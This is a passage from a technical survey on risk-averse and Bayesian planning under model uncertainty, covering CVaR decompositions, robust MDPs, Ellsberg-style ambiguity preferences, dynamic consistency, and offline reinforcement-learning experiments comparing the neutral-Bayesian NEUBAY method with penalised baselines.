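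A second version of the theorem replaces monotonicity with continuity, meaning that a small change in the distribution of returns changes the score only slightly. Scaling and additivity imply that the average of n independent copies of a return has the same score as one copy. As n grows, that average approaches the mean, so by continuity ρ must be the mean. So no continuous measure works for static models. The worst case is not continuous, since adding a one-in-a-billion disaster can change it completely.

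These results rule out a Bellman equation that holds for every MDP in the class, but a particular problem may still have one, as the machine problem does for quantiles. The results do not prove that the excluded objectives are hard to optimise by other means, although separate proofs show that optimising the static mean or the percentile criterion is NP-hard.

### Larger states

Adding information to the state is one way around the theorem. For a risk-neutral agent facing one fixed model, adding the belief gives a BAMDP. In the machine example, adding the number of periods survived is enough.

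For CVaR of the total return in a known MDP, researchers have added either the reward collected so far or the remaining risk level to the state. A small example shows the difference. An agent is equally likely to start in state A or state B. State B gives a reward of 10. In state A, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 4 and a coin toss for 0 or 20. The objective is CVaR at 50%.

| Method | Computed score | Choice in A |
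|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 5 | Coin toss |
| Collected reward added to the state | 5 | Coin toss |
| Risk level added to the state | 6.25 | Either |
| CVaR at every step | 4 | Sure 4 |

If the agent takes the sure 4, the worst half of outcomes are all 4s. If it takes the coin toss, the worst half are evenly split between 0s and 10s, which average 5.

Tracking the collected reward works because CVaR is the maximum over z of z − E[max(z − X, 0)]/α. For a fixed target z, the agent only has to minimise the expected shortfall below z, which is an ordinary planning problem once the state includes the distance to z. With z = 10, the expected shortfall is 2.5 for the coin toss and 3 for the sure 4, giving scores of 5 and 4. The drawback is that the state now includes a continuous variable, which many researchers have considered impractical.

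The risk level is more convenient because it always lies between 0 and 1. Chow and colleagues base their method on it, with an adversary that divides a budget for distorting probabilities among the next states. However, Hau and colleagues showed that the method can return a suboptimal policy however finely the planner divides the risk levels. In the true problem, the agent chooses its action in A before the adversary divides the budget, but the method reverses this order. It lets the agent take the coin toss at high risk levels and the sure 4 at low ones, so the adversary chooses a level of 0.625, where the two are equally good. The resulting score of 6.25 is more than any policy can achieve.

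Dynamic programming over the risk level does work for evaluating a fixed policy under CVaR, which may be why the error went unnoticed, and for optimising a quantile. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that the value computed for a policy that depends on the risk level can overestimate its true CVaR but never underestimate it. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial risk level, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

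The error also affects the risk-averse BAMDP search by Rigter and colleagues, which extends the same method. Its optimality claim does not hold in general, but the returns measured in its simulated episodes remain valid.

### Nested measures

Another option is to apply the risk measure again at every step, as Bayesian risk MDPs do. The Bellman equation then holds by construction, but the score is no longer law-invariant, meaning it no longer depends only on the distribution of the final payoff. Suppose a gamble pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 10 otherwise. If it is resolved in one step, its CVaR at 50%, the average over the worst half of outcomes, is 5. Now suppose a first coin toss either pays 10 or leads to a second toss for 0 or 10. The final payoffs have the same probabilities, but the second toss has a CVaR of 0, so the first becomes a toss between 10 and 0, and its CVaR is also 0.

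Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011) compare the two approaches in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*. Managers they spoke to felt that nested scores could be "overly conservative", and such scores have no simple relation to the original measure. But the paper shows that nesting does not always exaggerate risk. Making the original measure's set of distributions rectangular gives the least conservative coherent nested measure that never understates the original risk. For CVaR, the result is a nested CVaR that becomes more cautious at later steps. Rectangularity therefore adds pessimism here much as it does in robust MDPs.

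Applying CVaR once to the total has a different fault. The agent's preferences can change as events unfold. In the example above, the best plan at the start is to take the coin toss if A occurs. Once in A, an agent that reapplies CVaR at 50% scores the toss at 0 and prefers the sure 4. The nested agent plans from the start to take the sure 4, so it never has to abandon its plan. The choice between the approaches therefore depends partly on whether an interpretable score or a consistent plan matters more.

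### Time-varying risk levels and gradients

*RASR* keeps entropic risk and fixes the scaling problem by reducing β over time. The drawbacks are a time-dependent policy, a resampled model and a penalty on random outcomes.

The method requires the penalty on outcomes. If entropic risk covered only model uncertainty, a next state reached with a known probability p would contribute γp times its value to the expected return. The correct β for that state would then be γp times the original instead of γ times. Because β would depend on the probability of reaching the state under the agent's earlier actions, a schedule based only on time would not be enough.

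Gradient methods, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, avoid Bellman equations for the risk-adjusted score. They can stop at a local optimum, and a search that covers only stationary policies may miss the best policy, which may need memory.

### Why worst-case planning is so common

Benyamine and colleagues argue that their theorem explains why no new model with a Bellman equation followed the robust MDPs of 2005, despite much interest in quantiles and CVaR. For researchers who wanted a cautious objective and a fast exact algorithm for a static model, the worst case was the only option. They could still adjust the ambiguity set, which helps to explain why so much work has gone into its size and shape.

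Worst-case planning is therefore common partly because it was what people could compute, so its popularity is not in itself evidence that it is the right way to handle model uncertainty. Best-case planning has the same computational advantages, but nobody treats them as a reason for a hospital to plan for the most favourable model.

A designer who cares about both the mean and the tail may still use a robust MDP to generate candidate policies. Comparing these policies on the intended score is much easier than optimising that score, because the comparison requires only each policy's expected return under a sample of models.

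## How the formulations choose differently on the same data

Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or try an option that gives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The option has succeeded in three of four tries. The agent chooses only once, so discounting doesn't matter and the agent can't use what it learns from trying the option.

Four tries is a realistic number. A log of a million transitions that covers 10,000 states and 25 actions evenly contains only four tries of each action in each state, and most logs are less even.

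### Three successes in four tries

With a flat prior, the posterior for the success probability q is Beta(4, 2), which has mean 0.667 and standard deviation 0.178. The table shows the value each agent assigns to the option, which it takes if the value is above 0.5. The robust planner considers every q within the 95% Hoeffding bound of the observed frequency. The soft robust agent uses the observed frequency as its nominal model.

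| Rule | 3 successes in 4 tries | 300 successes in 400 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 5% quantile of the posterior | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| CVaR at 10% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Mean-CVaR, λ = 0.6, tail of 10% | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Robust, 95% interval | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Soft robust, KL penalty, β = 3 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

After four tries, only the agent that uses the posterior mean takes the option, but the others would take it too with less pessimistic settings. The posterior probability that q is below 0.5 is 19%, so an agent that uses a quantile above 19% takes the option. An agent that uses CVaR takes it if the tail includes at least the worst 44% of the posterior. The mean-CVaR agent switches at λ = 0.49, and the agent with a standard-deviation penalty switches at a coefficient of 0.94. Changing λ from 0.6 to 0.4 therefore matters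 more here than replacing the quantile with CVaR.

With 300 successes in 400 tries, the posterior standard deviation is only 0.022, and every agent that uses the posterior takes the option. The mean-CVaR agent now takes it at any λ, and the penalty coefficient would have to exceed 11.5 to change the decision.

The soft robust agent still refuses. By the equivalence that Zhang and colleagues proved, its value for the option is the entropic risk

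−(1/3) log( 1/4 + (3/4)e⁻³ ) = 0.416,

which depends on the frequency but not on the number of tries. (If the nominal model is the posterior mean instead, the value rises from 0.33 to 0.41, because the flat prior loses its influence.) For a nominal success probability p above one half, setting the entropic risk equal to 0.5 and writing y = exp(−β/2) gives

py² − y + (1 − p) = 0.

The solutions are y = 1, which means β = 0, and y = (1 − p)/p. The agent therefore takes the option only if β is below 2 log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 for p = 0.75. An agent with β = 3 will still decline the option however much more data it sees with the same success rate.

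### Whether caution should fade as data accumulate

Whether this refusal is a mistake depends on what β represents. An agent with β = 3 could know that q is exactly 0.75 and still refuse because it is averse to aleatory risk, in which case more data should not change its choice.

If β represents doubt about the model, the refusal is hard to defend. At β = 3, the adversary's model gives the option a success probability of 0.13. Three successes in four tries are 55 times as likely under q = 0.75 as under q = 0.13, and 300 successes in 400 tries are more than 10¹⁷⁴ times as likely. If β shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, it falls from 3 at 4 tries to 0.3 at 400, and the option's value rises to 0.72, close to what the posterior rules give.

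The same applies to the radius of an ambiguity set. In the table, the robust planner's interval extends 0.68 below the observed frequency after four tries and 0.07 below it after 400. A planner that keeps a radius above 0.25 refuses the option in both cases.

However, these calculations assume that the tries are independent and that q stays the same. Suppose the 400 records come from four clinics, 100 patients each. The treatment always worked in three clinics and never in the fourth, perhaps because of how the staff there stored the drug. For a fifth clinic, these data are about as informative as three successes in four tries. A posterior that treats the 400 patients as independent has a standard deviation of 0.022. A model that allows for differences between clinics would have one near 0.18, and adding more patients from the same four clinics would not reduce it.

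Change over time has a similar effect. If the success rate may have fallen by up to 0.3 since the data were collected, the worst case is 0.45 even with unlimited data. The radius should then be the sum of a statistical part that shrinks with n and an allowance for change that does not. The allowance has to come from other evidence, such as how much the rate has differed between past years or between clinics.

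Economists have built models in which ambiguity never disappears. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) describes an "ambiguous random walk" that moves up or down by one at each step. The agent believes that the probability of an upward move lies in a fixed interval around one half, whatever it has observed. In another example, the interval widens after large forecast errors, then narrows gradually. This design seems more useful for a planner, because a run of surprises is evidence that the model is wrong, but a posterior within a wrong model may only become more concentrated.

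### Ellsberg's urn

The agents in the table also differ in whether they distinguish known odds from unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment of 1961 isolates this difference. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are black, and the other 60 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a person chooses between two bets that each pay 10:

- black, or red;
- black or yellow, or red or yellow.

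Many people choose black in the first pair and red or yellow in the second. Each time they prefer the bet whose probability they know, which is one third in the first pair and two thirds in the second. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices, because the first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the opposite.

The pattern violates the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility in 1954. Under this principle, if two options give the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. Both bets in the first pair pay nothing on yellow, and both bets in the second pair pay 10 on yellow. The pairs are otherwise identical, so the principle requires the same choice in each. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) review the many experiments with such urns and the models economists built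 in response.

The table applies the main models to the four bets. Payoffs count directly as utility.

| Preference | Black | Red | Black or yellow | Red or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, symmetric prior | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Maxmin over every possible mix of red and yellow | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Multiplier, β = 0.3, equal nominal probabilities | 1.27 | 1.27 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
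| Same penalty, but the adversary cannot change the share of black | 3.33 | 1.43 | 4.77 | 6.67 |
| Smooth ambiguity, exponential with parameter 0.3, flat prior on the mix | 3.33 | 2.80 | 6.13 | 6.67 |

Three of the five rows show Ellsberg's pattern. The expected-utility agent is indifferent within each pair, and so is the agent with multiplier preferences, even though it is very cautious.

### Which preferences match which planners

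Each of these preferences corresponds to a way of planning, some more closely than others. The economic theories derive each formula from conditions on a person's choices, and so give reasons for using it.

Expected utility matches the neutral Bayesian exactly for a single choice, and also over time if the agent solves a Bayes-adaptive MDP. The match is looser for an agent that plans with the average model, which can misjudge its expected return when one unknown model holds throughout.

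Maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatised in 1989, matches the robust MDP. They replaced Savage's principle with weaker conditions, two of which matter most. Certainty independence requires that mixing both options with the same sure outcome leaves their ranking unchanged. Uncertainty aversion requires that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either one. A person whose preferences meet these two conditions and some standard ones maximises the lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions.

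Given the set, this is exactly the objective of a robust MDP, but the set has a different origin. In the theory, it describes a person's choices and reflects both their evidence and their taste for caution, so two people with the same data can have different sets. A robust planner usually builds its set from the data and a confidence level, and the axioms give no reason to choose 95% over 80% for that level.

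The mean-CVaR objective is also an exact case of maxmin, even though it starts from a posterior. Lobo and colleagues showed that it is a worst case over reweighted posteriors. With λ = 0.6 and a tail of 10%, the adversary can multiply the posterior density of any q by a factor between 0.4 and 6.4. The quantile is not a case of maxmin, because it can penalise hedging, which violates uncertainty aversion.

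Variational preferences, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, match the soft robust MDP. A person with these preferences acts as if an adversary could choose any distribution, subject to a penalty. For a single choice, this is the dual representation of a convex risk measure, so the match is exact. Over time, the match holds if the agent applies the penalty again at every step.

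These preferences weaken certainty independence, so an agent's choice can depend on the size of the stakes. Mixing an option with a sure payoff of zero scales it down. If every payoff in the first example is a tenth as large, the soft robust agent with β = 3 values the option at 0.072, more than the sure 0.05, and now takes it. A maxmin agent with a fixed set makes the same choice at both scales. A designer who thinks caution should increase with the stakes therefore has a reason to prefer a soft penalty.

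Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, which use the KL divergence as the penalty, match the KL version of the soft robust MDP. The urn example shows that they need not express ambiguity aversion. If the nominal model gives each colour a probability of one third, the bets on black and red have the same nominal distribution of payoffs and therefore the same entropic risk. The penalty for distorting the known share of black is the same as for an equal distortion of the unknown share of red.

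In the fourth row of the table, the adversary can change only the mix of red and yellow, and Ellsberg's pattern appears. A planner can do something similar by setting β close to zero where the probabilities are well established. A single β everywhere makes the agent averse to risk in general, not specifically to ignorance.

Smooth ambiguity preferences (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) match risk aversion over a posterior. The decision-maker calculates the expected utility under each model, applies an increasing concave function φ to it, and averages the results over a distribution on models. If φ(x) = −exp(−θx), this gives exactly the same ranking of policies as the entropic risk of R(π, P) over the posterior. The match is only loose for CVaR and quantiles, which depend on a tail rather than an average of φ.

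The families also overlap. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, note that variational preferences include all maxmin preferences and the smooth preferences with an exponential φ. In the smooth case, the adversary is penalized for reweighting the models, whereas in a soft robust MDP it is penalized for changing the transition probabilities.

A penalty on the standard deviation can violate monotonicity, the condition that an option that is never worse than another should not rank below it, so it does not fit any of these theories. Suppose an untested option succeeds either always or never, and the posterior probability of "always" is 1%. Its mean is 0.01 and its standard deviation is 0.0995. With a coefficient of 0.94, its score is −0.08, so the agent prefers a sure payoff of zero to an option that cannot pay less than zero. A designer can prevent this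 particular mistake by keeping the score from falling below the lowest possible payoff.

### Plans that the agent will not carry out

Critics of ambiguity aversion argue that it stops looking reasonable once decisions are made in sequence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2009) make this case with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose an agent will receive 10 if the ball is yellow and must add a bet on either black or red. A maxmin agent plans to bet on red, because red or yellow guarantees an average of 6.67, while black or yellow guarantees only 3.33.

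Before the agent places the bet, someone tells it whether the ball is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the agent updates each distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. The probability of black now lies between one third and one, and the probability of red between zero and two thirds. Betting on black guarantees an average of 3.33 and betting on red guarantees an average of only 0, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on black.

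An agent that foresees this switch would pay up to 3.33 not to hear the news. An agent that does not foresee it may do even worse, by paying a small fee to keep the bet on red available and then betting on black anyway. It would end up with less than if it had chosen black from the start. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that a statistician should be embarrassed to refuse free data.

Smooth preferences, as well as maxmin, can lead an agent to reverse its plan. The agent with smooth preferences in the table plans to bet on red, valuing that plan at 6.67 and the plan to bet on black at 6.13. If it learns that the ball is not yellow and updates its flat prior on the mix, it prefers to bet on black, which it values at 4.69, compared with 4.56 for red. A planner that applies entropic risk to a posterior can therefore reverse its plan too. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) show in *Dynamic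 Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that smooth preferences need a condition similar to rectangularity to avoid such reversals without making later choices depend on the past.

An agent can also force itself to follow its plan, but it then has to treat identical situations differently. Suppose yellow pays 10 if the agent first pays a fee of 3, and nothing otherwise. Paying the fee and then betting on red guarantees 3.67, and not paying and betting on black guarantees 3.33, so the agent pays and plans to bet on red. If the fee were 4, it would not pay and would bet on black. In both cases, once it learns that the ball is not yellow, it faces the same choice between black and red with the same information, except that it has paid the fee in one case and not in the other. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare letting the fee change the bet to the error of letting sunk costs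 affect decisions.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied in 2009 that these results reflect a trade-off, not irrationality. A theory can have any two of three features:

- it allows every attitude to ambiguity;
- it is consequentialist, so that choices depend only on what can still happen;
- it is dynamically consistent, so that the agent carries out its original plan.

On Siniscalchi's account, an agent that hears the news learns something but loses the ability to stick to its plan. It refuses information to avoid that loss, not because it dislikes information as such. If it could commit in advance to a response to each piece of news, information could never hurt, because the agent could always commit to ignoring it.

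A variant of the example separates these effects by letting an agent that hears the news choose afterwards whether to bet on yellow. Without the news, the agent must choose between a bet on black or yellow, which guarantees 3.33, and a bet on red alone, which guarantees nothing. With the news and the ability to commit, it can plan to bet on red if the ball is not yellow and on yellow if it is, which guarantees 6.67. Without commitment, it would switch from red to black, so its plan would again amount to a bet on black or yellow, which guarantees 3.33. The news therefore raises the guarantee by 3.33 only if the agent can commit.

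This reply is more persuasive for software than for people. A designer who computes a policy offline and then installs it commits the agent to every later choice, so the agent cannot switch. The objection applies again if the agent replans during an episode with an updated posterior, as many online methods do. Commitment also has the drawback shown in the sunk-cost example. A doctor could reasonably object to a treatment policy if it gave different drugs to two patients with the same condition and prospects because of an alternative that is no longer open to either of them.

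Epstein and Schneider (2003) give up the first of Siniscalchi's three features. They require maxmin preferences at every point in time and dynamic consistency between them. They prove that the set of distributions must then be rectangular and that the agent must update each distribution in it by Bayes' rule. The resulting recursion takes a minimum over next-step probabilities at every stage, as the robust Bellman equation does. A maxmin agent therefore needs rectangularity to follow its own plans, the same property that robust planning needs for fast computation.

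In the urn, however, this consistency leads the agent to reject the better plan. To make the set rectangular, the planner has to combine every possible probability of yellow with every possible probability of black given that the ball is not yellow. In one of these combinations every ball is black, although the agent knows that only 30 of the 90 are. With this larger set, a bet on red or yellow guarantees nothing, while a bet on black or yellow still guarantees 3.33, so the agent bets on black from the start. It never changes its plan and has no reason to avoid the news, but only because the better plan no longer guarantees anything. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that enlarging the set reverses Ellsberg's choice, and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings.

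There is no better rectangular set in this example. If the probability of black must be exactly one third, then the probability that the ball is not yellow times the probability of black given that it is not yellow must equal one third. The two factors vary independently in a rectangular set, so their product stays fixed only if neither varies. The set then contains a single distribution, and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. A consistent maxmin agent must therefore either settle on one distribution or ignore the known probability of black.

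Epstein and Schneider defend the larger set by distinguishing the models an agent considers possible from the set it uses to evaluate plans. A ball of models around a nominal one, measured by relative entropy over whole histories, is generally not rectangular, but the agent can calculate the range of next-step probabilities the ball implies and build the smallest rectangular set with those ranges. They see no intuitive choice that using the larger set would contradict in such cases, though they admit they cannot prove there is none. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent will learn and when. In the urn, the original set is rectangular if the agent learns whether the ball is black, but not if it learns whether the ball is yellow. They reject a theory of rational choice that works only for some kinds of news.

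*Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill, 2020) offers a different defence. An agent plans for the news it expects, which may differ from the news in the theorist's diagram. Hill describes an investor in a drug company who knows that the drug has a one-third chance of regular performance but not how the other two-thirds divides between good and bad. She may expect a report on whether the performance was bad, a full report or no report. Her initial preference then need not match her preference after one particular report, so switching after that report does not show inconsistency. Hill proves that if she is certain which kind of report she will get, consistency requires her initial set to be rectangular, and she does not make Ellsberg's choices. An agent of this kind refuses information only if accepting it would mean losing other information she expected.

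The second case applies to an agent in an MDP, because the agent knows in advance that it will observe every next state. Hill's argument therefore supports using rectangular sets in planning, but it does not reduce their extra pessimism.

The neutral Bayesian avoids all these difficulties. Its best plan at the start always remains best after each observation, and free information never lowers its expected utility. This is a strong argument for expected utility when an agent has to replan often. The argument is weaker when the agent can commit to a policy, or when the uncertainty is so small that the reversals rarely affect a choice.

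Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest why Ellsberg's choices seem so natural. In everyday life, the person offering a bet may have influenced the odds, so it makes sense to avoid bets on unknown quantities. People then apply this habit to urns that nobody has manipulated. By this argument, worst-case planning is directly justified for a security system whose opponents look for weaknesses, but not for a patient's response to a drug, which does not change to exploit the doctor's policy.

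### When the prior decides

A Bayesian's beliefs can be consistent without being reasonable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, concede that Bayesian methods do not explain how agents should form beliefs or what makes those beliefs reasonable. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, survey alternatives to the Bayesian approach for beliefs that no single prior can express. The lack of guidance on forming a prior matters most when data are scarce, because the prior may then determine the decision.

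The option with three successes in four tries shows how easily this happens. The table compares the flat prior with a sceptical Beta(1, 4) prior and an optimistic Beta(4, 1) prior.

| Prior | Posterior mean, 3 in 4 | 5% quantile, 3 in 4 | Posterior mean, 300 in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.44 | below 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Flat | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Optimistic | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

After four tries, the prior can matter as much as the attitude to risk. Even the risk-neutral agent refuses the option if it has the sceptical prior, and even the agent that uses the 5% quantile takes it if it has the optimistic one. After 400 tries, the three posterior means are within 0.01 of each other.

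A flat prior is not neutral, because it depends on how the designer describes the outcomes. Suppose the designer distinguishes 99 kinds of failure and gives the option a flat Dirichlet prior over all 100 outcomes. The prior then counts as 100 imaginary observations, only one of which is a success. After three successes in four tries, the posterior mean of q is 4/104, or 0.04, whereas with a single kind of failure it was 0.67 for the same payoffs and data. With 300 successes in 400 tries, the mean is 0.60, and the agent takes the option. Planners often use Dirichlet priors for MDPs with many states, so this effect can be large when each action has been tried only a few times. A prior that reflects which next states are plausible, or one with a smaller total weight, reduces the effect.

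A robust planner that uses a confidence interval needs no prior, but its choice here depends on the confidence level and the sure alternative as well as the data. After four tries, it refuses the option because its interval is wide enough to include a q as low as 0.07. It would also refuse after four successes in four tries, when the lower limit is only 0.32. This may be the right policy if the alternative is a proven treatment. If the alternative is itself poor or uncertain, refusing to use a prior mainly hides the designer's judgement.

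A compromise is to use several priors and take the lowest posterior mean. With the three priors above, the option's value is 0.44 after four tries and 0.74 after 400, so the caution fades without adjusting β. But this is a maxmin rule, and in a sequence of decisions it can produce the reversals described above unless the planner makes the set of priors rectangular.

A designer can also report how much the prior would have to change to reverse the decision. For a Beta prior with parameters a and b, the posterior mean after three successes in four tries is (3 + a)/(4 + a + b), which is above 0.5 as long as b is less than a + 2. A risk-neutral agent should therefore take the option unless its prior contains at least two more imaginary failures than successes. After 300 successes in 400 tries, the prior would need at least 200 more imaginary failures than successes to reverse the decision.

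## Experiments with penalised and Bayesian agents on offline data

A policy trained on a fixed dataset can usually learn from its actions after deployment because it acts many times in the same environment and sees the results, unlike an agent that takes or refuses an uncertain option only once. Ni and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested whether this chance to learn makes deliberate pessimism unnecessary by comparing penalised agents with neutral Bayesian ones, first on a problem with two actions and then on 33 standard datasets from simulated robots.

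### A bandit with one untried arm

The small problem was a bandit with two actions, called arms. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The dataset contained 1,000 pulls of this arm and none of the other. Ni and colleagues fitted an ensemble of reward models to these data and trained agents in it, with a penalty of λ times the models' disagreement. They then tested each agent on five bandits, in which the untried arm paid 1 with probability 0.01, 0.3, 0.55, 0.7 or 0.99. Each episode lasted 100 pulls.

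Since the models disagreed far more about the untried arm, a large enough λ made the agent pull the familiar arm every time, whichever bandit it faced. The agent with λ = 0 solved an approximate BAMDP. Its policy depended on the history, so it tried the new arm and then settled on whichever arm seemed better. It earned slightly less than the penalised agent when the new arm was worse, and much more when the new arm was clearly better.

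A simple rule shows why the gains are larger than the losses. Suppose an agent pulls the new arm ten times and keeps it only if at least six pulls succeed. Compared with always pulling the familiar arm, which yields an expected total of 50, the agent loses about 5 if the new arm succeeds with probability 0.01 and gains 49 if it succeeds with probability 0.99. Averaged over a flat prior, the agent earns 60 per episode.

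However, the agent explored only because the networks' predictions for the new arm lay on both sides of 0.5. The data contain nothing about that arm, so the predictions reflect the networks' design and random starting points. If all the networks had predicted a low value, the Bayesian agent would have kept to the familiar arm too. Exploration also carries little risk in the bandit, since a bad pull loses one reward and has no later effect.

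### A theorem about data coverage

Ni and colleagues also compare the two approaches mathematically. Their theorem uses a coverage ratio for a policy π and a possible model m:

C(π, m) = (average squared error of m where π goes) / (average squared error of m in the data).

The error is the total variation distance between m and the true model at a state-action pair, and the numerator measures this error along π's path under m. A high ratio means that π relies on parts of m that can hardly be checked against the data. The robust coverage ratio C_R(π) is the highest ratio for any model in the ambiguity set. The Bayesian ratio C_B(π) averages the numerator and the denominator over the posterior before dividing, so it cannot exceed the highest ratio among the posterior's models.

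The robust and Bayesian ratios can differ greatly. Suppose the posterior gives one model a weight of 90%, with a squared error of 0.02 on the policy's path and 0.01 in the data. A second model has a weight of 10%, with a squared error of 0.25 on the path and zero in the data. The second model makes the robust ratio infinite, while the Bayesian ratio is 0.043/0.009, or about 4.8.

Let π_R be the robust policy, π_B the Bayesian one and π\* the best policy for the true model. The theorem states that if γ is above one half, there exist a dataset, a finite set of models and a posterior for which, with some positive probability δ, π_B earns more than π_R in the true model by over

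K · ( √C_R(π_R) − √max{ C_B(π\*), C_B(π_B) } ),

where K = (8r_max/(1 − γ)²) · √(ln(M/δ)/n), M is the number of models and n the number of transitions. The true model must be in the posterior. Since the theorem only asserts that such a case exists, it does not show that Bayesian agents do better on offline data in general.

The proof first shows that the Bayesian policy loses at most K times the second square root, relative to π\*. This step applies to any finite set of models that contains the true one, as long as every model in the posterior fits the data as well as the best-fitting model. But the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, a million transitions, 100 models and δ = 5%, K is 220 r_max, while returns span only 200 r_max.

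The second part of the proof uses another two-armed bandit. The first arm gives a reward with probability ½. The second gives a reward with probability ½ + ε in the true model and ½ − ε in the only alternative model, and it makes up a small share b of the data. The robust policy never pulls the second arm, and the first arm is the same in both models, so the robust policy's coverage ratio is zero by the definition above. The Bayesian ratio for π\* is 1/b. The theorem's lower bound is then negative, so it does not show that the Bayesian policy is better.

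If the two models are equally probable, both arms have the same expected reward, so trying the second arm provides information without lowering the expected reward. In the true model, the robust agent loses ε at every step, whereas the Bayesian agent loses it only while it pulls the first arm, for example after an unlucky run of failures on the second.

### How NEUBAY works

NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", applies the same idea to robot control. It starts by training 128 neural networks on the dataset and keeping the 100 that best predict held-out transitions. These 100 networks serve as the posterior. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

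1. Pick a random point in a recorded trajectory, together with the history up to that point, and pick one network from the ensemble.
2. Let the policy act in that network's imagined world until the episode ends or the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset.
3. Update the policy and its value estimates on a mixture of recorded and imagined steps.

The network stays the same throughout a rollout, which matches the assumption of one fixed unknown model. The policy is a recurrent neural network whose memory can cover a whole episode of up to 1,000 steps, so it can learn to infer which world it is in. The algorithm does not subtract a penalty from the reward. When disagreement ends a rollout, the algorithm uses the estimated value of the last state, whereas MOReL would impose a large loss.

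Long rollouts are essential because they reduce the weight of that last estimate. In most of the 1,000-step tasks, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered the cut-off to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the dataset, most rollouts lasted about ten steps or fewer. The value estimates became far too high, and the average score on the main benchmark fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

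Such long rollouts also require a model whose errors do not explode. NEUBAY uses layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal features to a fixed size at every step. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so the prediction drifts at most in proportion to the number of steps. Without layer normalisation, the worst prediction errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests.

### Scores on 33 datasets

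The benchmarks rescale each policy's average return so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Scores can exceed 100 because the experts are not optimal. D4RL locomotion and NeoRL simulate running and hopping robots, and Adroit contains manipulation tasks such as hammering a nail. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best listed baseline |
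|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo, best model-based) |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ, best model-based) |

The four baselines in the last column are all conservative and had higher averages than NEUBAY. On Adroit, the best model-free method, ReBRAC, scored higher still, at 35.2. NEUBAY had the highest mean score on seven individual datasets, and three of these leads were statistically significant.

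The D4RL gap comes from a single dataset, hopper-medium, where NEUBAY scored 54.2 and VIPO 107.7. On the other 11 datasets, NEUBAY averaged 82.5 and VIPO 81.4. The gaps on NeoRL and AntMaze are spread over more datasets.

Ni and colleagues grouped the datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by how widely it covers the possible states and actions:

| Type of data | NEUBAY among the best |
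|---|---|
| Low quality | 5 of 11 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 5 of 7 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 3 of 15 |

"Among the best" means that a statistical test found no significant difference between NEUBAY and the top method. A method with erratic results can meet this standard more easily. On hopper-random, for example, NEUBAY scored 24.5 against a best score of 33.4, but its standard deviation across training runs was 28.5, so the difference was not significant.

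The weak results on narrow data are surprising, because the Bayesian agent did very well on the bandit dataset, which was as narrow as possible. Ni and colleagues suggest that their ensembles may model the posterior poorly when coverage is narrow. NEUBAY's cut-off for disagreement probably contributes too. The bandit experiment had no such cut-off. With one, every rollout would have stopped at the first pull of the untried arm, so the agent would never have practised using what it learned from that pull. On narrow robot data, the cut-off likewise ends most rollouts soon after they leave the region the data covers.

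### Adding a penalty or removing the memory

Ni and colleagues then trained NEUBAY with a reward penalty of λ times the ensemble's disagreement, divided by the average disagreement in the dataset. They also trained a memoryless version that saw only the current state.

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | No memory, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
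| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
| Adroit (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

(The last two rows leave out datasets on which NEUBAY scored close to zero.)

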